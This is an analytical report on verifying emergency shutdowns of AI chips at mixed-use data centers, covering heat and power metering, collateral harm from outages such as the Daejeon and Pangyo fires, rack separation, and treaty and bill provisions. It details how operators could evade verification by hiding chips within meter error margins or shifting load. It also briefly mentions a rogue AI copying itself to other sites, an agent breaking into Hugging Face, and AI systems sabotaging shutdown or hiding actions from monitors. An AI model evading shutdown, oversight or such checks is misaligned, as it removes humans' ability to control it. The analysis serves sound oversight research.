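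The smallest detectable load probably depends on how the operator distributes the heat. Suppose hidden chips draw 500 kilowatts at the 100-megawatt site. If the operator sends all their heat to one cooling unit built for 1.5 megawatts, the air might leave the unit 5°C warmer than it entered, and a drone could probably spot that. If the operator instead spreads the heat across the whole cooling system with the fans at full speed, the air would warm by less than 0.1°C, too little for any outside camera to detect reliably. But the fans would draw so much power that the electricity meters would show it.

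The verifier can close this gap by also requiring the operator to turn off the cooling for the AI halls, since chips can't run for long without it. In a hall with 18,000 cubic meters of air, 500 kilowatts would initially warm the air by more than 1°C a minute if the equipment and walls absorbed no heat. They would absorb some, so the air would warm more slowly, but an ordinary thermometer would still show the rise well before a training run could finish.

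Inspectors inside the building can do better still. Even two idle AI servers would stand out in a hall of cold ones. The newest racks send most of their heat into water, and there the camera should point at the pipes. Inspectors can also measure the heat in the water directly:

**heat removed (kW) = flow (liters per second) × 4.2 × temperature rise (°C)**

At full load, with a temperature rise of 10°C, the 100-megawatt site would need about 2,400 liters of water per second. An error of 0.1°C in measuring that rise would shift the power estimate by a megawatt, which is what about 770 H100s use, so this check is less precise than a good electricity meter. After a shutdown the pumps should be off, and any flow would need an explanation.

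## Who is harmed when a mixed-use data center loses power?

Cutting power to a mixed-use data center to stop its AI chips also shuts down the other machines there, which banks, hospitals and government offices rely on. Economists call this a negative externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Scher and Thiergart also use the term but don't estimate how large the harm would be. Accidents that shut down whole data centers provide some evidence of its size.

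### What shares a building with AI chips

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft group their data centers into regions and usually divide each region into availability zones. Each zone is a cluster of data centers with its own power supply, separate from those of other zones. A typical zone holds ordinary servers, storage, databases and networking equipment. Many zones also hold AI chips, partly because customers want to use them close to their own data. A hospital group's patient records could be stored in the hall next to one where an AI developer rents chips.

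Cutting power to a mixed-use data center harms people beyond the companies that use it directly. The cloud company loses revenue, and a hospital's software supplier loses its servers. The hospital then loses its appointment system, and its patients can't book visits.

The AI chips themselves may also be running inference that businesses depend on. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing access to a model could disrupt work built around it overnight. He is discussing the withdrawal of models, but a power cut would have the same effect on those users.

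### Three facilities that went dark

On October 15, 2022, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in the basement of a data center in Pangyo, near Seoul. The operator, SK C&C, housed servers there for Kakao and Naver, two of South Korea's largest internet companies. Heat from the fire probably knocked out some of the backup power (UPS) units, according to the official findings reported by Choi and Cha in *Announcement of Digital Service Disruption Investigation Results by Relevant Ministries*. EPRI's *Failure Event* records that the fire department also cut power to the building, because spraying water on live equipment is dangerous. Tenants lost both grid power and their backup. Naver restored most of its main services within 20 minutes to 12 hours, but Kakao took 127 hours and 33 minutes. Users filed 105,116 damage claims over the Kakao outage.

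The second fire began on September 26, 2025, at a data center in Daejeon that belongs to South Korea's National Information Resources Service and hosts hundreds of government systems. Contractors relocating UPS batteries had switched off only one of eight breakers on the battery racks, Kim reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The fire directly damaged 96 systems. It also disabled the temperature and humidity controls, so the government shut down the rest to stop them overheating, which took 647 systems offline according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*. Daejeon is a useful comparison for a deliberate shutdown because officials switched off most of these systems themselves. Full restoration took 95 days.

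The best cost estimate also comes from the Daejeon fire. The data center's operator first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, but state auditors put it at 351.1 billion, or about $260 million, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The lower figure covered only direct damage, while the auditors included costs to society, according to Segye Ilbo's *“보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*. If the whole difference is social cost, more than four-fifths of the harm fell on people outside the data center. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value lost time, but the harm to outsiders was probably much larger than the direct damage.

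The third case is physically the closest to a full power cut. On March 1, 2026, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets in and around Dubai at the time, but Amazon did not confirm that they caused the outage, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department shut off the building's power and its generators, AWS said in a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*.

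By the next day, two of the region's three zones had no power, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data center struck by ‘objects’* (2026). Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) reports at least 60 disrupted cloud services. AWS expected recovery to take at least a day because it had to repair the cooling and power systems, according to The Express Tribune's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026).

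### Which services stopped

The table shows what the two South Korean fires interrupted. The Kakao examples come from Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea's government to grill Kakao after data center fire*. Most of the government examples come from Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025) and an early report in Sakshi Post.

| Kind of service | What stopped | What people could do instead |
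|---|---|---|
| Login and identity | KakaoTalk accounts, the government's mobile ID | Use another way to log in, if the app offered one |
| Payments and transport | Kakao Pay, the postal bank, the Kakao T transport app | Use competing services |
| Public services | Online complaints, cremation bookings | Visit a local office or phone each crematorium |
| Public health | National reporting of infectious diseases | Report by phone, fax or online form |
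| Government's own work | The ministries' intranet | Approve travel and purchases on paper |

The harm spreads furthest through login systems. Between 43 and 47 million of South Korea's 51 million people used KakaoTalk, and many other companies' apps relied on it to log users in. Those apps could fail even if their own servers were running normally in another building. Kakao Bank ran in a different data center and reportedly escaped the outage, but a later Data Center Dynamics article, *Korea's ICT ministry gives Kakao, SK and Naver one month*, lists it among the affected services.

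Networks can spread the harm in a similar way. In the Emirates, customers outside the first zone to fail soon had trouble with basic tasks such as assigning internet addresses, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026). An inventory of a building's machines therefore doesn't show everyone who depends on the building.

The public health case is more encouraging. The national system was down for about a month, but officials set up a telephone hotline for the most urgent diseases and had online forms ready for others within 24 hours. For selected diseases, the forms captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official records after the system returned. Some essential work can continue without its usual computers if staff improvise quickly, though few hospitals could run an intensive care unit this way.

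### Why some backups worked and others didn't

Failover means moving a service to other machines when its usual ones stop. Whether it works depends on what the operator keeps at the second site. The times below are rough estimates for when only the first building loses power.

| Arrangement | What remains available | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Backup in the same building | Nothing until the power returns | As long as the outage, plus the restart |
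| Copy of the data elsewhere | The records, but no running service | Hours to weeks |
| Standby servers elsewhere | The service, once staff or software switch it over | Minutes to hours |
| Service running at two sites at once | The service, if one site can carry the full load | Seconds to minutes |

Naver recovered quickly because it had duplicated its services across data centers. Kakao also had a backup system at another site, but couldn't activate it because the tools for authorizing the switch ran on servers in the building that had lost power, according to Daum News' *ICT Ministry completes its probe of Kakao service outage*. Investigators told Kakao to duplicate these management tools to an especially high standard.

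Most services in Daejeon had no standby servers. Kim reports that only 54 of the center's 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used seven of those after the fire. Of the 690 backup installations, 237 were in the same server room as the originals. The government had reprimanded Kakao for poor redundancy in 2022, but its own data center was no better prepared three years later.

Cost is probably the main reason. Running a service at two sites can require almost twice the hardware, so operators do it only for services they consider essential. In October 2026, the South Korean government announced that it would run its 76 most important systems at two sites and aim to restore them within an hour. That is about 0.5% of its roughly 15,000 systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. The government also plans to copy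 the data of many other systems, but those would take longer to restart.

### Warning time, lost data and slow restarts

The fire at the Pangyo data center started at about 3:19 p.m., and tenants' services lost power about three minutes later, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT "Prompt Support for Recovery from Fire Incident at Pangyo Data Center"*. That may be enough time to save a few files, but not to shut down thousands of connected servers in the right order. An operator who agrees to a power cut could give customers hours or days of notice, but a government trying to stop an attack might give them only a few minutes.

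Data loss is a smaller danger in a deliberate power cut than in a fire. The Daejeon fire destroyed an internal drive with 858 terabytes of officials' files, which Asia Economy's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* describes as virtually unrecoverable. A 2021 fire in Strasbourg destroyed an entire data center of the French cloud company OVHcloud, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SK's Li-ion batteries blamed for data center fire behind Kakao outage*. A sudden power cut leaves stored files intact, but it can damage a database during an update. For example, a payment could leave one account without reaching the other. Well-designed databases can repair this damage when they restart, but someone has to check them.

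Services usually return well after the power does. Power returned to the Pangyo data center after about 86 hours, and Kakao needed another 42 hours to restore everything. Asia Economy's *Some services like KakaoTalk partially restored today* reports that Kakao had planned for a 20-minute recovery in its manual, but about 32,000 servers had gone down together. The order in which systems are restored matters because a shop can't take payments until its database, network and login system are all working.

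Recovery in Daejeon was slower still. A week after the fire, staff had restored 110 of the 647 systems. The fire had damaged only 96, so at least four-fifths of the undamaged systems were still off. The 95-day total is a poor forecast for a planned power cut, because crews in Daejeon had to clean dust from the equipment. But staff also failed to follow their own priorities, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return.

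In the Emirates, AWS was still waiting for the authorities' permission to turn the power back on more than five hours after the strike. Customers of a data center under a verified power cut could face a similar wait while the operator negotiates with the verifier.

### What changes if many sites go dark

These accidents affected one site, or a few sites in one region, so companies elsewhere could keep working. An emergency order against AI training might cover dozens of data centers at once. A company's backup site could then lose power too, or lack the capacity for everyone who suddenly needs it.

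Suppose a service is spread across several sites of equal size. If some of them go dark, the others can take over all the work only if each was running below this share of its capacity:

**highest safe load = 1 − (sites lost ÷ total sites)**

A service with three sites can survive losing one if each normally runs at no more than 67% of its capacity, and losing two if each runs at no more than 33%. Few companies would pay for that much idle equipment. For services to survive an order that cut power to half of a country's cloud sites, every site would have to be running at half capacity or less beforehand, and the remaining machines would also need the right software and data.

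Improvised substitutes could also fail. South Korea's disease-control officials used forms hosted by Naver and Google, which worked because those companies' data centers still had power. A shutdown order covering the large cloud companies might have taken the forms offline too.

A verified power cut could also last longer than the outages in these accidents. After each accident, the operator wanted to reconnect as soon as it was safe, but a verified cut is supposed to last as long as the halt in training, which could be months. Non-AI services in the building would then have to move permanently to another site, and a backup designed for a few days might not be adequate.

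On the other hand, governments and operators can prepare for an agreed halt. Governments could give hospitals and banks time to move their computing elsewhere, begin with sites that host few other services, and avoid a sudden drop in electricity demand, which can disturb the grid. Operators could separate AI chips from other machines in advance. A planned halt at one site would therefore probably do less harm than the accidents did, but a sudden order covering many sites could do far more.

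### Does a grave emergency justify the harm?

Supporters of a strong shutdown power can reasonably reply that preventing a catastrophe justifies a week without payment apps. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji accept a version of this argument. They write that a serious enough incident may justify a more disruptive action, though they also warn that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage and suggest looking for the least disruptive action that would stop the incident.

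That seems right in principle. The difficulty is that officials have to decide before they know how serious the incident is. A simple model shows why this matters:

**cut the power if p × D > C**

Officials should cut the power when p is greater than C ÷ D, where p is the probability that doing so would prevent the disaster, C is the collateral harm, and D is the damage the disaster would cause. Suppose the disaster would cause $100 billion in damage. If cutting power to one mixed-use facility does as much harm as the Daejeon outage, about $260 million, a 0.3% chance of preventing the disaster is enough to justify it. If the order covers 100 such facilities, the collateral harm is $26 billion and the threshold rises to 26%. The threshold could be higher still, because the harm per site grows when failover stops working. For a disaster that might kill millions of people, the threshold would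 be far lower.

This model doesn't account for delay. Officials who need a 26% chance rather than 0.3% will want more evidence, which could take hours or days to collect. In the meantime, a rogue AI could copy itself to other sites, so collateral harm can delay a justified shutdown until cutting the power is less likely to work.

This hesitation to interrupt services may have slowed the response in Daejeon. The data center asked firefighters not to spray water on its equipment because it feared damage to the network, according to The Korea Times. Staff also did not cut all the power to the server room, although their emergency manual required it. This is weaker evidence of hesitation, because the manual was on one employee's computer and nobody had distributed it, so staff may simply not have known what to do.

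The firefighters in Pangyo and the Emirates cut the power anyway. They could see the danger and had clear authority, and cutting electricity is routine in firefighting. An official facing an AI emergency might have only computer logs and experts who disagree about them, and would also expect blame for the outage. Kakao's co-chief executive resigned four days after the Pangyo fire, as Kang reports in *Kakao Whon Namkoong resigns after massive outage causes chaos South Korea* (2022), although he hadn't ordered the power cut.

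Practice would make the decision easier, but a full rehearsal in a mixed-use facility causes some of the harm it is meant to prepare for. Daejeon's fire drills lasted about ten minutes on average and didn't cover battery fires. After the Pangyo fire, the government ordered SK C&C to train for disasters and to make it possible to cut power to an affected area from outside it. It also told Naver to rehearse the complete loss of its main data center.

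Operators can test part of this more easily by briefly disconnecting a site from the network, which forces other sites to cope as if that site had lost power. Such a test might have revealed Kakao's authorization problem. It wouldn't show whether the breakers work or how long thousands of powered-down servers take to restart.

Shared buildings also give an operator a reason to resist a shutdown. A government that wanted to protect its AI program could keep payment systems and hospital records in the same facilities, so that meeting any demand to cut the power would cut off those services too.

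## Can the AI chips be switched off while everything else stays on?

The AI chips can usually be switched off separately. A partial shutdown, which cuts power only to the AI chips, lets hospitals and banks keep their services. The physical work is fairly simple. Convincing a verifier that the chips are off is harder than after a full shutdown, because the building still draws a lot of power and some of it could be running hidden AI chips. How much harder depends mainly on the building's wiring.

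A mixed-use facility whose computers draw 100 megawatts might use 60 for AI chips and 40 for everything else. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the 60 megawatts would power about 46,000 H100s in 5,770 servers.

### Disconnecting only the AI racks

Staff shut down the AI servers as they would in a planned full cut, but then open and lock only the circuits that supply the AI racks. If a distribution panel feeds only AI racks, its main breaker disconnects them all at once. If the panel also feeds ordinary servers, staff have to disconnect the AI racks one by one.

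Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and inspections. *Article VII* of the MIRI draft treaty, in a version on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lists measurements of network traffic. These measurements would suit a partial shutdown, because chips with no network connection can't take part in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart's example of chips stacked on a table is the easiest case to check, because a camera is enough to show that the chips have no power, cooling or network. At the 100-megawatt facility, fifty pairs of technicians, each pair taking half an hour per server, would need about two and a half days to empty the racks. So an operator in a hurry would open the breakers first and remove the servers later, if at all.

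The camera also can't show that the pile includes every chip. The operator might have kept some servers running elsewhere in the building and put empty cases in their place. Inspectors can count the servers and test a random sample to see whether they work. If 192 of the 5,770 were fakes, enough for the operator to keep about 1,500 chips running, testing 90 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

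### How AI racks differ from ordinary ones

A verifier might not have to enter the building if AI chips and other machines need very different amounts of power and cooling. In 2026 the difference is large. A rack of ordinary servers typically draws 5–15 kilowatts, a rack with four H100 servers about 40, and Nvidia's 72-chip racks 120 or more. *Microsoft fires up Fairwater AI superfactory linking sites into one virtual supercomputer*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gives about 140 kilowatts for racks at Microsoft's newest AI sites.

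Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that data centers will have to move from air to liquid cooling. He said they will also need new ways to deliver power, because the power per rack is growing exponentially.

| | AI racks | Ordinary server racks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical power | About 40 kW with H100s, 120–140 kW with newer chips | 5–15 kW |
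| Cooling | Liquid for the newest chips, air for many H100s | Usually air |
| Network | Very fast links to thousands of other chips | Slower links, mostly to users and storage |
| Load over a day | Close to full power during training | Rises and falls with customers' demand |

These differences help an inspector inside the site more than an observer outside it. At 10 kilowatts per rack, the facility's 40 megawatts of ordinary computing would fill 4,000 racks. Its 60 megawatts of AI computing would fill only 500 racks at 120 kilowatts each, so the inspector could ignore most of the building. If those racks have their own liquid cooling loop, the operator can also switch off its pumps, and the inspector can watch one pump room instead of 500 racks.

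The pump check doesn't work for air-cooled H100s, which may share their air conditioning with the servers next to them. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a state could fairly easily disguise the difference in cooling equipment at a secret data center. Disguise is much harder when inspectors can walk up to the pipes.

### Two megawatts that nobody can explain

Suppose the verifier has only a meter for the facility's whole computing load. After the partial shutdown, it should read 40 megawatts. If the verifier's estimate of the non-AI load could be wrong by 5%, the number of chips that could be running unnoticed is:

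**40,000 kW × 5% ÷ 1.3 kW per chip ≈ 1,500 chips**

That is about 3% of the AI chips in the building, but they could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in 19 days. They would reach the stricter limit for existing models, 10²³ operations, in less than two days. The AI-only site with half a megawatt of unexplained power could hide about a quarter as many chips.

A 5% margin is probably optimistic, because the load on ordinary servers varies with customer use. It differs, for example, between 3 a.m. on a Sunday and noon on a payday. If the error were 11.4%, the average for Newkirk and colleagues' model of H100 servers, about 3,500 H100s could run within the margin.

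A worse problem is that the operator controls how the 40 megawatts are used. It could move a quarter of the ordinary work to another city and switch on 7,700 H100s in its place. The meter would still read 40 megawatts, and the chips would finish a forbidden run in less than four days. The 5% figure is therefore meaningful only if the verifier can check how much power the ordinary servers draw, as well as whether the total matches the declaration.

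### Giving the AI halls their own feed

The verifier can avoid most of this by measuring the AI side directly. If the AI halls have their own feed and meter, the reading after the shutdown should be zero except for perhaps 100 kilowatts of lights and pumps, however much power the other servers use. Even if the verifier couldn't account for any of those 100 kilowatts, they would power only 77 H100s, which would need just over a year to perform 10²⁴ operations.

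Designers often install a link between feeds so that one can take over if the other fails. The operator has to lock that link open. The AI halls' generators and batteries need locks as well, or the chips could run without drawing power through the meter.

The operator could still hide some AI chips within the other 40 megawatts, but would first have to move them into the ordinary halls. A 10-kilowatt rack can power roughly one H100 server, so 1,500 chips would take up about 192 racks. A 120-kilowatt rack of newer chips couldn't run there without new power and cooling equipment. The verifier can count the servers in the AI halls and put a camera on the doors, which is much easier than predicting the electricity use of thousands of ordinary machines.

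Without a separate feed, the verifier needs much more access. One option is to meter every panel that supplies AI racks. Covering 60 megawatts would take about 300 meters at the panel size Meta uses, and the meters would help only if no ordinary servers shared those panels. Otherwise, inspectors need wiring diagrams, cameras on each AI rack, and readings from the non-AI racks too.

An operator may have good reasons to refuse that last request. Scher and Thiergart note that some data centers run governments' classified networks, so foreign inspections could be politically difficult. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centers' power went to non-AI work. Inspecting all of that work would intrude on many people and reveal very little about AI. With a separate feed for the AI chips, the verifier only needs to enter the switch room and the AI halls.

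### What each degree of separation costs

An operator can separate AI chips from other machines by rack, hall, feed, building or campus. The table applies each option to the 100-megawatt facility. The costs and times are rough estimates.

| What the AI chips have to themselves | Extra cost | Time to cut their power | What the verifier must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks in a shared hall | Very little | About half a day, with 20 pairs of technicians | Every AI rack, and possibly the other racks |
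| A hall, with a shared power supply | The cost of rearranging machines | Minutes to an hour | Several breakers, and any cables between halls |
| A hall and a feed | Tens of millions of dollars to rewire 60 MW | Minutes | One feed, its backup power and its links to other feeds |
| A building | $400–600 million to house the other 40 MW elsewhere | Minutes | The building's supply and backup power |
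| A campus | Little for a new site, very high for an existing one | Minutes, or longer to protect the grid | Every power source on the site |

The estimate for a separate building assumes $10–15 million per megawatt. The facility's 46,000 H100s would cost about $1.15 billion at $25,000 each, so housing the other machines separately would cost a third to a half as much as the chips.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would try to keep AI chips away from unrelated machines, because mixing them could make it harder to verify what the chips are doing. The notes to the draft describe this separation as "not strictly necessary", however, because AI chips often share data centers with other machines today, and moving them might cause more trouble than monitoring them where they are.

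That argument is fair for routine monitoring, where inspectors are watching the AI chips anyway, but it leaves out the harm to everyone else when the whole building loses power. Preventing one outage as costly as Daejeon's, about $260 million, would save several times the cost of a separate power feed, but less than the cost of a separate building.

A hall with its own power feed looks like the best choice for most existing sites, and a separate building or campus makes sense for new ones. Both have to be built before an emergency, since large transformers and switchgear often take a year or more to arrive. Scher and Thiergart rate AI-only data centers as highly feasible, with a lead time of one to two years.

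### The industry is separating training, but much less of its inference

Some AI developers already build separate campuses for AI, for their own reasons. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin covers 315 acres, with three buildings and hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips on a single network. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* contrasts it with typical cloud data centers, which run many small, independent jobs such as websites and email. A second Fairwater site, in Atlanta, is for training and serving frontier models, not mixed cloud work, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

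The Atlanta site also differs in its backup power, which matters for a shutdown. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the AI chips there can do without on-site generators, UPS batteries and a second supply path. w.media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta* reports that Microsoft chose the city because its grid could supply power 99.99% of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. That much downtime is tolerable for a training run but might not be for a payment system.

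Disconnecting the grid in Atlanta should therefore stop the AI chips almost at once, while any ordinary servers with their own backup power keep running. The site has some energy storage to smooth its demand, so the operator would have to isolate that too. A sudden cut would also leave no time to save a final checkpoint.

A shutdown is harder to verify when a training run spans separate campuses. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes connecting its AI sites to work together, and the two Fairwater campuses are roughly 700 miles apart. An operator could switch off every AI chip in Wisconsin and continue a shared run more slowly in Atlanta.

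Bianchini and another speaker at the National Academies workshop said that data centers for inference are unlikely to be very far from their customers, because people are waiting for answers. Many AI chips also remain in ordinary cloud regions, close to customers' data. Bianchini expected training infrastructure to be substantially smaller than inference infrastructure. If he is right, AI-only training campuses will hold a minority of the world's AI chips.

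But he was speaking in November 2024, and the Fairwater evidence comes from a single company. A count of AI chips in mixed and AI-only buildings would settle the question, and a chip registry could provide that count if it also recorded what else is in each building.

### AI clusters need ordinary machines too

An AI data center needs more than AI chips. Ordinary processors prepare the training data and manage the jobs, and storage servers hold the data and the checkpoints. Even at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, about 10% of the capacity is for older or general-purpose servers cooled by outside air, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*.

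The draft treaty deals with this by allowing "ancillary" hardware, meaning machines that support the AI chips. Cutting power to these machines does little harm because nobody outside the AI project depends on them. There are also few of them, which makes verification easier. If ordinary servers used 10 of a site's 100 megawatts, a 5% error in measuring their power would leave enough unaccounted for to run about 385 H100s, instead of 1,500.

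It can be hard to decide which machines count as ancillary. A database that supplies documents to a chatbot supports the AI chips, but a hospital might use the same database for its records. An operator that wanted to make a shutdown more disruptive could label many other machines as ancillary. A practical test would be whether anyone outside the AI project would notice if the machine were off for a month. Inspectors could apply it by asking for a list of outside customers, then disconnecting the ancillary servers from the network for an hour to see whether any outside users report a problem.

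### Switching off inference

Shutting off only the AI chips would still cause some harm, and this objection is harder to answer. If a clinic uses a model to read scans, it loses the model when the chips running it lose power, even if its patient records have been moved to another building.

Companies use the same chips for training and inference, which makes it more likely that a power cut would stop both. In a post quoted by w.media, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the company's Fairwater data center as part of a "fungible fleet" that can handle any workload. Microsoft also writes that its AI data centers power OpenAI and its own Copilot assistants, so a power cut at a site like Fairwater could interrupt millions of conversations along with a training run.

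Keeping training and inference in separate halls would help, but the two overlap. Microsoft points out that training is no longer a single large job. It now includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and the generation of synthetic data, in which a model writes material for another model to learn from. Both use a lot of inference. Chips that stay on to answer the public's questions could therefore also help train a new model at another site.

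One option is to leave a few chips on for essential services and cap the data rate between groups of them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips would draw about 170 kilowatts. Alone, a group would need more than seven months to perform 10²⁴ operations, although it could reach 10²³ in about 23 days. Inspectors would have to watch the network cables to make sure nobody joins the groups together.

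Operators can also move inference more easily than most other services, because another site with a copy of the model and spare chips can take over within minutes. This would work if one campus shut down, but not during a halt that covered most of a country's AI chips, because the spare chips would be off too.

In the longer term, developers could use chips that can only do inference. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing inference chips aren't a safe substitute, because people have already adapted one of Amazon's for training. Chips that can't be used for training would take at least two years to develop and test, and manufacturers would then have to mass-produce them.

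The strongest reply is that separation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't remove all the harm. Payments, logins and cremation bookings all failed in the South Korean outages, and all of them can run on ordinary servers. If the clinic loses its scan-reading model but keeps its patient records, its doctors can still read the scans themselves. This reply will weaken as more services depend on AI, which is a reason to decide in advance which services should keep their chips during a shutdown.

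### Concentrating AI chips in fewer places

Supporters of a verified halt also want AI chips in a small number of large, registered sites, because inspectors can't watch thousands of small ones. Barnett and colleagues list this as one of the technical steps for a halt and think it would take significant effort. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering tax incentives or infrastructure support to universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers. Another option is to give them cheap access to shared chips, so they don't need to own any.

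Moving AI chips into large data centers can make it harder to separate them from other computers. Suppose a university keeps 100 H100s in the same room as its payroll servers. If it moves them to the nearest large cloud data center, there is one fewer small mixed site, but a large mixed site gets bigger. A power cut there would now affect the university's researchers, the cloud company's customers and whoever was training the suspicious model. A hospital that keeps a few AI chips next to its patient records might have to send those records elsewhere for analysis if it moved the chips.

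A few large AI-only campuses would satisfy both aims. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to build more data center capacity before moving chips there. They don't consider the move too burdensome for small owners, who could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. The operator of each campus could put small owners' chips in a hall with its own power feed, so that officials could stop a frontier training run without interrupting a university's cancer research.

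Under the draft treaty, owners within the 16-H100 limit (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) could also usually keep their chips where they are. The hospital could therefore probably keep its chips and records together.

Scher and colleagues also mention a staged schedule in which governments could, for example, deal with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This order suits separation because the largest training sites are often already AI-only campuses. Mixed cloud regions and university machine rooms would have more time to install separate power feeds or move their chips elsewhere, but a government could also use that time to hide some of the chips.

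Scher and Thiergart advise against using military bases as sites for a few large, closely guarded data centers, because a government is less likely to admit foreign inspectors to a place where they might learn military secrets. MIRI's drafts are inconsistent on this. Scher and colleagues write that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities, while the otherwise very similar notes in If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* suggest that a treaty might forbid this. For a verified power cut, the case against military sites seems stronger, because inspectors need to reach the breakers, and a fence and armed guards can protect the chips at a civilian campus too.

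## What do laws and proposals say about cutting power and about shared buildings?

Most laws and bills on emergency shutdown deal with stopping AI software and leave decisions about electricity to the operator. The MIRI draft treaty does cover the power supply, but no government has adopted it. In some places, laws written for power shortages already let officials reduce a data center's supply from the grid.

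The table compares the draft treaty and three American texts on four points that matter for a mixed-use facility: who may order a shutdown, whether the order covers electricity, how anyone checks that the operator obeyed, and what happens to the building's other users. The American texts are the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is still a bill; SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024; and SB 6, a Texas grid law from 2025.

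| Text | Who may order a shutdown | Electricity or software | How officials check | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty, Article VII | An international inspectorate, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Electricity | Inspectors or other approved methods, continuously | Governments should try not to mix AI and non-AI machines |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | Mainly software | Company's confirmation, then an audit or inspection | Notice to users of the AI system |
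| California SB 1047 | The developer, or a court | The developer's choice | Yearly outside audits | The developer considers critical infrastructure |
| Texas SB 6 | The grid operator, through the utility | Grid electricity only | The utility's own equipment | Exemptions for some critical customers |

### When the draft treaty would require chips to be off

Under Article VII of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025, operators would accept inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors at every declared data center. If the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, judges that these methods can't rule out forbidden training, the operator must power off the AI hardware, and inspectors must continually verify that it stays off.

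The inspectorate doesn't need evidence of cheating. Scher and colleagues think today's remote-monitoring technology probably has security holes that a chip's owner could exploit. Until the technology improves, chips would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to stay off.

The treaty's numerical limits determine which runs and which chips the rules cover:

| What the limit applies to | Limit | Above the limit |
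|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised training | 10²² operations | The developer reports its code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run |
| Further training of models from before the treaty | 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| New training runs | 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, unless the inspectorate grants an exception |
| Size of a chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents, in speed or memory | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

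An H100-equivalent is 989 trillion half-precision operations per second, the rated speed of one H100. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach the first limit in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume the chips use a faster, less precise number format, so their two-year estimate is shorter than the four or five years given earlier for the same chips.

Under the draft treaty, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. One of the draft's examples is three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Read literally, this definition would combine the chips of unrelated tenants who share a building. Two tenants with 16 H100s each would together have a covered cluster, although neither would have one alone. The treaty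 would need a rule for which of them has to register it.

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the inspectorate's decisions. Either government could therefore apparently block an order to power off chips in its own data centers, so the rule would bind smaller countries more firmly. The other government could respond with what the draft calls protective actions, which might include disabling a persistent violator's chips.

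Article VII doesn't mention the other machines in a building. The draft defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as well as chips, so if AI chips share a cooling system with a bank's servers, an order to power off all AI hardware could switch off the bank's cooling too. An order limited to the chips and the circuits that feed them would avoid this.

Scher and colleagues write in their notes that data centers can probably be shut down "without much collateral damage", and give this as one reason not to require sites far from cities. They seem to be thinking of danger to people living nearby. The claim is reasonable for an AI-only campus, but the Daejeon outage shows it doesn't hold for every data center.

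### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident", such as the system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would not get direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

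The actions listed in Lieu's July 13 draft are stopping inference, cutting off or suspending users, and shutting the system down. The draft doesn't mention electricity or data centers. The German broadcaster DW describes the idea as disabling or throttling technical processes rather than using a physical switch.

The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could perhaps order a power cut as well. But the order would go to the company that offers the AI system. That company may rent chips in someone else's building and have no access to the switch room.

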